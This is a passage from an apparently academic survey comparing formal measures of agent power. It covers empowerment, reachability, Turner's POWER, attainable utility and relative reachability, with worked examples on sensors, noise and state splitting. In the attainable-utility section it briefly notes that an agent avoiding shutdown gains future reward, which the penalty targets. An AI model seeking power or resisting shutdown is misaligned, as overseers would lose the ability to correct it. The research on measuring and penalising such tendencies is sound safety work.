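The best sensors were of two types. Near the source, the points formed a compact blob that showed roughly where the agent was relative to the source. Further away, they formed an arc centred on the source that showed only the agent's direction. The points of an arc are about equally far from the source, so a small move can change which one is nearest to it. The 2008 paper moved the starting position away from the source one cell at a time, and the best sensor changed from blob to arc at about 12 cells. Arcs had already appeared in the evolving populations at shorter distances, but they scored lower there. The paper compares the switch to a phase transition.

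In the reverse experiment, they fixed the sensor at 16 points, which gave a rough direction to the source, and used the algorithm to evolve a set of at most ten actions, each a jump of up to four cells horizontally and vertically. The table gives the scores from the companion paper.

| Starting position relative to the source | With the best evolved sensor (bits) | With the best evolved actions (bits) |
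|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 0) | 4.322 | 4.000 |
| (10, 10) | 3.907 | 4.000 |
| (20, 0) | 3.248 | 2.807 |
| (20, 10) | 2.858 | 2.807 |
| (20, 20) | 2.807 | 2.807 |

Each row in the first column has its own sensor, so those scores don't rank the positions under a single sensor. If the sensor showed the agent's exact position, every row would score log₂ 41 ≈ 5.36 bits, because the agent can reach 41 cells in four steps from anywhere. In the second column, the scores near the source equal log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the limit set by the fixed sensor. With longer jumps allowed, all six positions reached 4 bits, so giving the agent more power to act produced the kind of flat map that Salge and colleagues warn about.

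Many different sets of actions scored equally well, while the best sensors far from the source were almost identical in every run. Klyubin and colleagues explain the difference by saying that an agent can choose its actions, but its sensors have to pick up information in whatever form the environment supplies it. They expect real animals to have less freedom in their actions, because moving uses energy.

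The cost term is needed because, by the data-processing inequality, a coarser sensor can never give higher empowerment than the finer one it came from. Without that term, evolution would not favour dropping a useless distinction. The companion paper illustrates this with animals that live in total darkness. If eyes have a cost, a fitness measure based on empowerment favours losing them. But if the animals can produce a flash that their eyes detect, the same measure favours keeping the eyes, even if the flash is useless to the animals.

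In this design, an extra sampling point can also reduce empowerment. Suppose the agent is 20 cells east of the source, with one sampling point to its north and one to its south. It can control which point is nearer the source by moving north or south. If evolution adds a point five cells to the agent's west, that point is always nearest, so the reading never changes and empowerment falls to 0 bits. The inequality doesn't apply here because the old reading can't be recovered from the new one, so the new sensor isn't a refinement of the old.

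The penalty is small, only 0.02 bits for 20 points. The 2008 paper describes its value as arbitrary and uses it to choose the sensor with fewer points when sensors are otherwise equivalent. The limit of 20 points matters much more near the source, because 4.322 bits is log₂ 20. An agent starting at the source with 41 points could identify every cell within its reach and score 5.36 bits before a penalty of 0.041 bits.

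The kind of sensor available matters even more than either limit. A sensor made of sampling points depends only on the agent's position, so its four-step score can't exceed 5.36 bits. If evolution could also build a sensor that recorded the agent's actions, that sensor would score log₂ 625 ≈ 9.29 bits at every position, the highest score any sensor could reach. Unless the candidates are restricted, a search for the sensor with the most empowerment will therefore end with one that can't rank positions.

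### How recent papers choose the sensor

Klyubin and colleagues count what the agent itself perceives. They illustrate this rule with a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. The patient never perceives the result, so doesn't know of this control. The neurosurgeon's instruments and the patient's senses are two sensors on the same brain, and Klyubin and colleagues use the patient's senses. Recent papers choose different sensors, partly because they use empowerment for different purposes.

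Some papers count only what the agent senses at the end. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) uses the final raw sensor reading and action sequences chosen in advance, and notes that its results don't cover the full block of readings or agents that adapt along the way. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) scores a pair consisting of the observable state and the agent's beliefs. Its reading is the final observable state together with the observation the agent makes there. The paper's reason for leaving out earlier observations is that empowerment considers all possible future trajectories, not one realised path. That justifies averaging over paths, but a measure that counts the whole record does this too, so it doesn't explain why earlier observations should not count.

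Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do the opposite for a human who works alongside a robot. They count the full sequence of states and let the human respond to each one, because the human in their model sees the state while acting. They describe the result as the most generous measure of the human's available influence. By the data-processing inequality, no sensor that processes this sequence can give the human a higher score. However, a sensor that gives higher scores can still rank the states differently. On the open grid, a full record of positions gives every cell 11.6 bits, even with a pushable box nearby, while a sensor that shows only the final positions of agent and box favours the cells near the box.

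*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* uses a sensor that selects some components of the state with a matrix and adds noise to them. It justifies the selection on the ground that an agent need not care about its whole state. With two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each agent senses its own angle. In a flock of 125 agents, each senses its own heading. When each agent in the flock maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In earlier work by Charlesworth and Turner, agents that maximised the number of different views they could reach formed a cohesive, aligned flock. The 2026 paper stresses that the choice of sensor matters, but the two models also differ in their actions and in how they calculate the scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensor.

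Salge and colleagues had already suggested choosing the sensor to steer behaviour. To make an agent concentrate on changing its location, a designer can calculate empowerment from a location sensor alone. Choosing a sensor this way specifies part of a goal.

Tsiokos treats the output lens as specifying what counts as outside the agent. He argues that the lens and the time horizon help define the level of description at which an agent exists at all, so they are not arbitrary additions by an observer. He concludes that empowerment values are comparable only when the lens and horizon match. The reversal next to the wall shows why, since the cell beside the box has more or less empowerment than the open grid depending on the sensor.

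Csaky defines separate quantities instead of relying on a single choice of sensor. State empowerment, which he uses in his main argument, measures control over the final state of the environment. Observation empowerment measures control over what the agent observes. In the deterministic case, it equals state empowerment only if the agent's observations distinguish all the final states that a capacity-achieving choice of actions uses. Interface empowerment measures control over the conditions of observation, such as where a camera points. An agent may have a lot of one and little of another. For example, someone who can turn the camera but can't touch anything in view has interface empowerment but can't change the scene.

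The remaining choice is whose model supplies the channel table. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment, which depends on its body and its world, from the agent's own estimate, which depends on its model of them. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use the agent's estimate. They define empowerment as the capacity of the channel from actions to the observations the agent anticipates, and they vary the agent's internal model to produce zero, intermediate and high agency in a simple maze task. They study the agent's reasoning, and for that purpose they hold that having a model of the world matters, whether or not the model is correct.

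Measuring control depends heavily on having a correct model. Tsiokos gives an example in which an outside schedule determines what happens next and the agent's actions have no effect. A model that mistakes the schedule for the agent's choice gives 1 bit, while the correct model gives 0. The data-processing inequality holds within each model, but it can't relate the two scores because the mistaken model isn't a processed version of the correct one. Even with a perfect sensor, an agent may therefore prefer a room where it wrongly believes the light switch works to a room where it has a little real control.

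## Continuous readings and the choice of noise level

By the data-processing inequality, processing a sensor's readings cannot raise the score. In a world with finitely many states, a sensor that shows the whole state also gives every situation a finite score, so a modeller could always use that sensor and avoid having to choose one. But for quantities that vary continuously, such as position, speed and temperature, the finest sensor usually gives an infinite score.

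### Why exact readings give infinite empowerment

Suppose an agent can move a slider to any point on a one-metre scale, and a sensor shows its position exactly. If we divide the scale into *N* equal parts and merge the readings within each part, the agent can choose any of the *N* merged readings, so it has log₂ *N* bits of empowerment. Merging can't raise empowerment, so the exact sensor gives at least log₂ *N* bits. This holds for every *N*, so the exact sensor gives infinite empowerment.

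A slider one millimetre long also gives infinitely many bits, as does any state in which the reading varies continuously with the action. Only states where the agent can choose among finitely many results have finite scores. The exact sensor therefore can't rank the long slider above the short one.

An infinite score also does not mean that the agent can achieve much. Ji and colleagues prove that, in continuous settings, a state can have unbounded empowerment even though the agent there can barely adapt to a continuous reward. For example, an agent that can turn a dial with perfect precision, but only within a millionth of a degree, has infinite empowerment. Yet any reward that varies smoothly with the angle is nearly the same at every angle the agent can reach.

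In a computer simulation, the score is finite but no more useful. The agent has a limited number of action sequences, and almost every one produces a slightly different reading, so nearly every state gets the same maximum score, as it would if the sensor recorded the agent's actions. Salge and colleagues call this value meaningless and point out that a deterministic simulation has no natural noise level to limit it.

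### Adding noise, rounding or measuring volume

The most common repair is to add random error to the reading. Let the reading be *S = gA + Z*, where *g* is the distance the reading moves per unit of action and *Z* is Gaussian noise (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The agent could still drown out the noise with enormous actions, so the modeller also limits their average power, *E(A²) ≤ P*. The capacity is then

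$$\mathfrak{E}=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{g^2P}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The fraction is the signal-to-noise ratio. If the agent controls several independent dimensions, their capacities add, and the agent must divide its power among them. The best division, known as water-filling, starts with the dimension where the signal is strongest and extends to weaker ones once extra power would increase capacity as much there. Salge and colleagues say that they limited power in this way because it makes the problem tractable, and that other limits would probably suit a real robot better.

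Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, argue that the added noise models limited precision in acting or sensing, which they consider a natural assumption for a physical robot. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* similarly says the noise models a realistic sensor. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, give only the technical reason that a small amount of noise keeps the capacity finite.

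Salge and colleagues mention that a little noise also helps a planner choose a few action sequences to represent many. With noise, sequences that end far apart count for more, because their results overlap less. Without it, two sequences that end in neighbouring places count as much as two that end on opposite sides of the world.

If the noise is much smaller than the typical distance between results, every state scores close to the maximum, and if it is much larger, the effects of different actions blur together. Jung and colleagues found no systematic way to set the noise and chose it by trial and error for each task, along with the time horizon and the simulation's step size. In their simulations, an agent that sought only empowerment swung a pendulum up and balanced it, kept a bicycle upright and brought a two-link gymnast into a handstand. The noise variance was 0.01 for the pendulum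 and the gymnast but 0.001 for the bicycle, and the researchers used the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect.

According to Salge and colleagues, changing the time step and the power limit can make a pendulum controlled in the same way swing in cycles or come to rest hanging down. In the formula above, doubling the power limit has the same effect as halving the noise variance, so the noise level can affect the map of scores as the power limit does.

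A second repair is to round the readings to a fixed resolution ε. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, call the result ε-empowerment and accept either rounding or an explicit noise model. They argue that thermal and sensor noise already give physical agents a finite resolution. To compare how much control different systems get per joule, they require researchers to report the convention and keep it the same across systems. They describe the resulting numbers as relative to a benchmark, not universal.

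Rounding can create differences in empowerment that don't exist in the world. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with readings rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has 0 bits. If the modeller rounds down instead, the agent has 1 bit at 1.0 and 0 bits at 1.5. The line is the same everywhere, so the ranking depends only on where the bin boundaries lie. If the agent's actual sensor had those boundaries, the difference would be real.

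Some modellers choose the bins so that each contains about the same number of observed readings. Any renaming that keeps the readings in order also keeps the same readings in each bin, because the boundaries move with the readings. But the bins depend on which readings are common in the data, and so on how the agent behaved during data collection.

Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, replace capacity altogether. Their measure uses differential entropy, the continuous counterpart of entropy, which for a reading with probability density *f* is

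$$h(S)=-\int f(s)\log_2 f(s)\,ds.$$

A reading spread evenly over an interval of length *L* has differential entropy *h(S)* = log₂ *L*, the largest of any distribution on that interval. When the action determines the reading exactly, *h(S|A)* is minus infinity, so the mutual information *h(S)* − *h(S|A)* is infinite. Daubt and Redder drop the *h(S|A)* term and keep the largest possible *h(S)*, which is the logarithm of the volume of the region the agent can reach.

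They justify the change by showing what happens when small noise is present. Gaussian noise has a differential entropy of log₂(σ√(2πe)), or about log₂(4.13σ). If the agent can reach any point in an interval much longer than the noise, its capacity is therefore

$$\mathfrak{E}\approx\log_2 L-\log_2(4.13\,\sigma).$$

If the noise is the same in every state, the second term is too. Dropping that term therefore doesn't change the ranking, and the state with the largest log₂ *L* has the most empowerment, however small σ is.

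The dropped term can still matter if the score is multiplied by another reward. Daubt and Redder train a simulated drone on a navigation reward multiplied by log(*cV*), where *V* is the volume it can reach without a collision and *c* is a safety setting. The constant *c* has the same place in the score as 1/(4.13σ) in the formula above, so changing it is like changing the noise. On 100 test maps, the drone succeeded 82% of the time with the navigation reward alone, 89% with *c* = 10, 92% with *c* = 1 and 99% with *c* = 0.5. They report no significance tests, so chance may account for part of the differences. Chung and colleagues also leave out the noise's entropy, but they add empowerment to the task score, so a constant doesn't change which plan scores highest.

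### A rail and a tabletop

When states differ in how many dimensions the agent controls, reducing the noise can reverse their empowerment ranking. Suppose an agent can slide a block along a straight rail in one state and around a tabletop in another. In both states, the sensor shows the block's position on a floor plan, with independent Gaussian noise in each coordinate. The agent's power limit lets it vary the block's position with a standard deviation of 31.6 cm along the rail, or 3.16 cm along each axis of the tabletop.

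If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the rail has one dimension with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000. The other coordinate shows only noise and adds nothing. The tabletop has two dimensions with a ratio of 10 each. The scores are

$$\tfrac12\log_2 1001\approx 4.98\ \text{bits}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\times\tfrac12\log_2 11\approx 3.46\ \text{bits}.$$

Cutting the noise's standard deviation tenfold multiplies each ratio by 100. The rail's empowerment is then ½ log₂ 100,001 ≈ 8.30 bits, and the tabletop's is log₂ 1,001 ≈ 9.97 bits.

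| Standard deviation of the noise | Rail (bits) | Tabletop (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1.73 | 0.14 |
| 1 cm | 4.98 | 3.46 |
| 3.2 mm | 6.63 | 6.63 |
| 1 mm | 8.30 | 9.97 |
| 0.1 mm | 11.63 | 16.61 |

At low noise levels, each tenfold reduction in noise adds about log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits of empowerment for every dimension the agent controls. As noise falls, the tabletop's empowerment therefore grows twice as fast as the rail's and overtakes it when the noise is about 3.2 mm.

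Daubt and Redder's result doesn't cover this comparison. Their derivation treats a single real-valued reading, gives every state the same amount of noise and uses the entropy of the exact reading in place of the noisy one. That substitution is accurate only if the noise is small compared with the region the agent can reach and that region has as many dimensions as the reading. The rail fails the second condition because it is a line on a plane, so its area is zero and its log-area is minus infinity. A score based on area therefore always ranks the tabletop above the rail, which agrees with the capacities at 1 mm but not at 1 cm. If the block had a millimetre of play on the rail, the area would be positive, but the rail would still behave like a line until the noise was smaller than the play.

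The same problem can arise with a single reading. Suppose a switch has three positions ten units apart, and a dial covers a range of one unit. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the switch gives almost log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment and the dial gives at most half a bit. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the switch still gives 1.58 bits, but the dial gives about 4.6.

The ranking that holds as the noise approaches zero is a definite rule, but it isn't a plausible measure of control. It compares the number of dimensions first and uses volume only to break ties, so an agent that could move a block by a micrometre in each of two directions would outrank one that could move it a kilometre along a rail.

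### Speed or kinetic energy

Adding noise can also break the invariance under relabeling. Suppose an agent controls a 2 kg cart. In one state it can give the cart any speed from 0 to 1 metre per second, and in another any speed from 10 to 11. A speedometer shows the speed with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 metres per second. Both ranges have the same length, so the two states have the same empowerment, about 4.6 bits.

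The kinetic energy of a 2 kg cart, in joules, is the square of its speed in metres per second, so renaming each speedometer reading *s* as *s*² turns the speedometer into an energy meter. (A reading that noise pushes below zero becomes minus its square, so that no two readings get the same name.) Because this renaming is one-to-one and applies to the reading with its noise, the invariance proof holds and both states keep their scores. The renaming also changes the noise, so an error of 0.01 m/s in the speed becomes an error of about 0.01 joules at 0.5 m/s but about 0.21 joules at 10.5 m/s.

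Now suppose the modeller squares the exact speed and then adds noise of standard deviation 0.01. In the first state the agent can choose any energy from 0 to 1 joule, so the score is unchanged. In the second it can choose any energy from 100 to 121 joules. That range is 21 times as long, so the score rises by about log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits, to 9.0, even though the cart and the agent's control over it are the same as before.

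Switching from speed to energy can reverse a ranking. If the first state allowed speeds from 0 to 4 metres per second, it would rank 2 bits above the second on the speedometer. Its energies would run from 0 to 16 joules, and with equal noise on the energy scale the second state would rank log₂(21/16) ≈ 0.39 bits above it. Differential entropy gives the same reversal, because it depends on the lengths of the ranges. Converting metres to centimetres adds the same constant to every state's differential entropy, so it doesn't change the ranking. Squaring can change it because it stretches some ranges more than others.

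When noise is added to the readings, a change of units can change empowerment. Jung and colleagues gave the pendulum's angle and angular velocity the same noise variance, 0.01, which for the angle is a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, or about 5.7 degrees. If someone recorded the angle in degrees and kept the variance at 0.01, the standard deviation would be only 0.1 degrees, about 57 times smaller. The angle would then count for much more relative to the velocity, and more states would approach the maximum of log₂ 125 ≈ 6.97 bits that the agent's 125 action sequences allow.

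Salge and colleagues avoid this error when they simplify noise that differs between directions. They rescale the readings and the noise together until the noise has unit size in every direction, which leaves the capacity unchanged. Distances are then in units of noise, and the capacity depends on how many of these units the agent can cover.

Empowerment is unaffected by renaming because it depends only on whether readings are distinct, not on how far apart they are. A continuous sensor without noise can give infinitely many distinct readings, so a finite score requires a rule for when two readings are too close to tell apart. A noise model, a rounding grid or a measure of volume can supply that rule, but each depends on the scale the modeller uses for the readings. The noise model is therefore as much a part of the representation as the list of readings.

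For a real robot, an engineer can measure the noise instead of choosing it. The error is measured on the instrument's own scale, and converting the readings to another scale converts the error too, so the capacity stays the same. This method works for the robot's own sensor, but not for a simulated agent or for a description of the world's state that no instrument records.

Takahashi and Hayashi's rule of reporting the noise and holding it fixed makes results reproducible, but noise is fixed only relative to a chosen scale. Two teams could both report Gaussian noise of 0.01 in every state, one on the cart's speed and the other on its energy, and still disagree about which state gives the agent more control.

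## Reachability and average optimal value under the same changes

Like empowerment, several other formal measures of power depend on how the world is described. Three of them are the number of states an agent can reach, the average reward it could earn across many possible goals, and how much an action changes what it could earn. Renaming leaves all three unchanged, but splitting one outcome into two affects them differently.

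### Three other measures

Reachability, the simplest alternative to empowerment, counts the states that the agent has some chance of reaching. In a deterministic world, the logarithm of this count at a fixed horizon equals the empowerment over the full state.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A goal is a reward function *R*, which gives every state a number. The agent discounts the future, so a reward *t* steps away counts γ*ᵗ* times its face value, for some rate γ between 0 and 1. Write *V\*_R*(*s*, γ) for the most discounted reward that any policy can collect from state *s*. Then

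$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big],$$

where the average runs over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose the agent chooses between two final outcomes, X and Y, and stays in whichever it picks. For each reward function, the bracket is γ/(1 − γ) times the larger of *R*(X) and *R*(Y), so POWER is the average of that larger reward. A common default, which Turner and colleagues also use in their examples, is to draw rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. POWER is then 1/2 with one outcome, 2/3 with two, and *n*/(*n* + 1) with *n*. In this setting, the reachable count *n*, the empowerment log₂ *n* and POWER all rank states in the same order.

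Attainable utility is a measure of actions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed it to stop robots from doing irreversible damage while they carry out a badly specified task. The designer picks auxiliary reward functions *R₁*, …, *R_N*. Let *Qᵢ(s,a)* be the most reward the agent could collect under *Rᵢ* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

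$$\mathrm{PENALTY}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

The agent's task reward then falls by λ times this penalty, divided by the total *Qᵢ(s,∅)* so that its scale is comparable across situations. In the grid-world experiments, the auxiliary functions were random, with values between 0 and 1, and five of them were enough to prevent side effects in one test. The penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown gains the ability to earn later rewards, and the designers wanted to discourage that too.

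The penalty can be compared with the other measures using an action that locks the way to Y, leaving only X. Counting only the final rewards, this action lowers the average amount the agent can earn from 2/3 to 1/2, so the average penalty for each auxiliary function is 1/6.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines a closely related measure, relative reachability. It scores how easily the agent can reach each state, then averages the reductions in these scores over all states. Without discounting, a state's score is the highest probability that any policy ever reaches it. Attainable utility becomes relative reachability under mild conditions if we ignore gains and use one auxiliary reward function per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

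### Renaming states and copying actions

Renaming states does not change how many the agent can reach. POWER also stays the same, provided that when X is renamed Z, every reward function in the distribution gives Z the reward it gave X. Independent, identically distributed rewards need no adjustment, because shuffling them among states gives the same distribution. Attainable utility also stays the same, provided its auxiliary reward functions are relabeled in the same way.

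Renaming states can reverse their ranking by POWER if the rewards are not renamed with them. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution that rewards only one inescapable final state gives that state the highest possible POWER. Swapping its name with that of a state with many options, while leaving the rewards unchanged, changes the POWER of both.

Their main theorems deal with this by considering every way of reassigning the rewards among the states. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates one of these theorems. If the futures available from *s* contain a copy of those available from *s′*, up to a renaming of states, then *s* has at least as much POWER as *s′* for most reassignments, meaning that at least as many reassignments favour *s* as favour *s′*.

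Duplicating an action, so that two actions lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, also leaves all of these measures unchanged. Each measure depends only on the set of possible futures or its best member, and duplication doesn't change that set. *Conservative Agency*, by Turner and colleagues, called empowerment "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". That is wrong for single-step channel capacity, but right for the approximation that gives every action equal probability and for open-loop planning when action labels differ between states.

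Copies do matter to an agent that has to find the useful action. Turner and colleagues describe a state where half the actions lead to one outcome and half to a second. A neighbouring state has ten to the power of ten billion actions, of which one leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth and all the rest to a fifth. POWER, empowerment and the reachable count are all higher for the state with three outcomes, although an agent choosing actions at random would almost certainly never find two of them. The paper therefore defines a version of POWER that uses the policy the agent would follow instead of the best one. For a state that leads to both of these states, with uniformly distributed rewards, this version is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that can find three of the outcomes, and 5/6 for one that can find all five.

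### A coin toss splits an outcome

A finer description splits X into X₁ and X₂. Whenever the agent chooses X, a coin toss that no action affects decides which of the two it ends in. Empowerment stays at 1 bit, by the proof given earlier for readings that split at random, but the reachable count rises from 2 to 3.

POWER falls. If X₁, X₂ and Y have independent uniform rewards, choosing X is now worth the average *M* of two rewards, while choosing Y is worth a single uniform reward. Given *M* = *m*, Y is worse with probability *m*, and the average of the larger value is

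$$m\cdot m+\int_m^1 u\,du=\frac{1+m^2}{2}.$$

The average of *M*² is the variance of *M* plus its squared mean, 1/24 + 1/4 = 7/24. POWER is therefore (1 + 7/24)/2 = 31/48, or about 0.646, down from 32/48 before the split. An average of two rewards varies less than one reward, so the agent gains less from being able to choose it only when it is high.

Splitting X into *k* equally likely parts gives a POWER of 5/8 + 1/(24*k*), which tends to 5/8 as *k* grows. If we split Y as well, the expected reward of both options approaches 1/2 for almost every reward function, so POWER approaches 1/2. A state with no choice has the same POWER, yet the agent here can still choose between X and Y with certainty.

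The effect can also reverse a ranking. An agent with three reliable outcomes has a POWER of 3/4, and an agent with two has 2/3. If the modeller splits two of the first agent's outcomes into a hundred equally likely parts each, its POWER falls to about 0.63, below the second agent's. Its empowerment is still 1.585 bits, compared with 1 bit for the second agent. The theorem about copies no longer covers this pair, because the first agent can now reach only one outcome with certainty, while the second can reach two. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make it hard to satisfy the theorem's requirement that futures be similar.

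The same calculation in reverse shows that merging states can raise POWER. Replacing X₁ and X₂ with a single state X that has its own independent uniform reward raises POWER from 31/48 to 2/3. POWER with independent uniform rewards therefore lacks the one-way guarantee that the data-processing inequality gives empowerment.

A defender of POWER can reply that the new rewards cause the rise. If X inherits the average of the rewards for X₁ and X₂, POWER stays at 31/48. Merging can never raise POWER under this rule, provided that shuffling rewards among the merged states leaves the original distribution unchanged. For each reward function, POWER takes the best of several weighted sums of rewards, so the best value for an average of reward functions can't exceed the average of their best values. Averaging the rewards within each group of merged states is the same as averaging the reward functions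 produced by every shuffle within the group, and each shuffled function has the same distribution as the original.

This restores the guarantee, but the reward for X is no longer uniform, so a modeller who begins with the coarse description would need to know how many finer states X contains. Hoel and Aaronson disagreed about the same choice in causal emergence: whether to reset a distribution at each scale or carry it over from the finest one. If we instead start from the coarse description and give X₁ and X₂ the same reward that X had, POWER stays at 2/3 after the split. Both rules are consistent, and the states alone don't determine which to use.

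Merging states cannot increase the number of reachable states, but garbling can. For example, a sensor that shows a random digit whatever the agent does has ten possible readings but gives the agent no control. The count also includes outcomes that depend entirely on chance or on someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) makes this criticism of relative reachability and attainable utility in a setting with an AI assistant and a bystander. The bystander's actions can lose much of their influence while the same states remain accessible, so a reachability measure may not change even though empowerment falls.

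When the coin splits X, the penalty for locking the way to Y falls from 1/6 to 7/48, since the agent can earn 31/48 with the way open and 1/2 with it locked. Relative reachability changes more. Averaged over the outcomes alone, the penalty for losing Y is 1/2 with two outcomes and 1/3 with three. Splitting any state in the model, even one the agent never visits, enlarges the denominator. The denominator is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action has the larger penalty, but it does affect how much the penalty weighs against the task. A weight that works under one description may therefore be too small or too large under another. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists the lack of a principled way to set the penalty weight λ among the limitations of attainable utility preservation.

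### A copy that the agent can choose

Suppose instead that a new action takes the agent to X′, which differs from X only in a trivial respect, such as the colour of a light. The number of reachable states rises from 2 to 3, empowerment from 1 bit to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, and POWER from 2/3 to 3/4.

The penalty for locking the way to Y falls to 1/12, because the agent can still choose between X and X′, so average optimal value drops only from 3/4 to 2/3. The loss of empowerment also shrinks, from the whole bit to 0.585 bits.

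In the table, the sensor shows the full state, and every state has an independent uniform reward, including any state that the change adds.

| Description | Empowerment (bits) | Reachable outcomes | POWER | Average penalty for locking the way to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between X and Y | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Outcomes and their rewards renamed | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Second button for X | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
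| X split by a coin toss | 1 | 3 | 31/48 | 7/48 |
| New action leading to a copy of X | 1.585 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 |

Empowerment differs from the other measures only in the coin toss case. It ignores distinctions that no action can influence, but counts any that an action can, however trivial. If the modeller gives X and X′ equal rewards, POWER ignores the difference between them and stays at 2/3. Empowerment ignores that difference only if the sensor merges them.

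### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Their alternative, which they call a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility, starts with a list of goals, each a set of states that the person might want to bring about. For each goal *g* it estimates *C_g*, the probability that the person would attain *g* if they were pursuing it, with a discount for delay. Individual power is then

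$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

The exponent ζ rewards reliability. Under one of their axioms, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses, so ζ must exceed 1. They recommend ζ = 2.

Suppose there is no discount and each final state is a goal. With X and Y, the score is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, the same as empowerment. After the coin toss splits X into X₁ and X₂, a person who tries for either one reaches it only half the time, so the score with ζ = 2 is log₂(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.585 bits. Merging X₁ and X₂ raises it back to 1 bit. This version has the same weakness as POWER, and the remedy is similar. The goals have to be translated along with the states, as the rewards are for POWER. If the goal "X" becomes "X₁ or X₂", the person still attains it with certainty and the score does not change.

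When ζ = 1, which Heitzig and Potham's axiom excludes, the scores for X₁ and X₂ add up to exactly what X contributed before the split, and the total stays at 1 bit without any adjustment to the goals. They prove that in this case the score is never lower than empowerment for a fully rational person making one choice among final outcomes.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess a hidden variable from limited information, to derive a bound in the other direction for closed-loop empowerment. Someone who can attain many different goals must leave evidence of which goal they were pursuing, so their empowerment can't be too small. High empowerment doesn't guarantee that someone can attain their goals, because they may influence only details that are irrelevant to all of them.

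### Turner's objections to empowerment

Turner and colleagues give two reasons for preferring POWER, and Turner repeats in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that it "seems better".

One objection to empowerment is that it requires an arbitrary horizon and doesn't account for the agent's discount rate. A state's empowerment can depend on whether the number of steps is odd or even, in which case it approaches no limit as the horizon grows. For example, suppose a hub has two side rooms, each of which leads only back to the hub. An agent that starts at the hub can be in either room after an odd number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number, it must be back at the hub, so its empowerment is 0. With uniform rewards, the hub's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

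The objection is fair, but POWER also depends on a time horizon, set by the discount rate γ. Suppose agent A chooses now between two places that both lead to the same final state, while agent B passes through a single place and then chooses between two final states. A has higher one-step empowerment, and B has higher two-step empowerment. POWER is (1 − γ)·2/3 + γ/2 for A and (1 − γ)/2 + γ·2/3 for B, so it is higher for A when γ is below 1/2 and higher for B when γ is above 1/2. One advantage of POWER is that an agent may really have a discount rate, in which case γ describes the agent and the modeller need not pick it. Many of the theorems also hold for every γ.

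Their other objection is that empowerment over the final state ignores control over the states along the way. Suppose an agent goes first to A or B and then to C or D, where it stays. In a restricted world, A leads only to C and B only to D. In a flexible world, the agent can reach C or D from either A or B. In both worlds, empowerment is 1 bit over one step and 1 bit over two. But if the rewards are at A and D, the agent can collect both only in the flexible world. With γ = 1/2 and uniform rewards, POWER is 37/60 ≈ 0.62 in the restricted world and 2/3 in the flexible one. The gap vanishes as γ approaches 1, because the final state then outweighs the earlier one.

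Turner and colleagues also suggest measuring the capacity of the channel from the agent's policy to the whole sequence of states, allowing only policies that always choose the same action in the same state. This fixes both examples. The hub has two such policies, and they produce different sequences at every horizon, so empowerment is always 1 bit. In the world with A, B, C and D, the restricted version allows two sequences, or 1 bit, and the flexible version allows four, or 2 bits. Their objections therefore apply to empowerment over the final reading, not to channel capacity itself. They still prefer POWER because it is already defined in terms of optimal value, the standard quantity in these models.

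### Oberman's four requirements

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, reaches a more favourable verdict on empowerment. He studies an AI system that can only give advice, and how much control a person loses as they come to rely on it. He requires a measure of power to

1. work without a probability distribution over reward functions;
2. track the ability to make outcomes different, and not how good the available outcomes happen to be;
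3. be exactly zero when the adviser's messages have no effect, and equal a direct agent's power when the person always complies;
4. yield a number for how much the person has lost.

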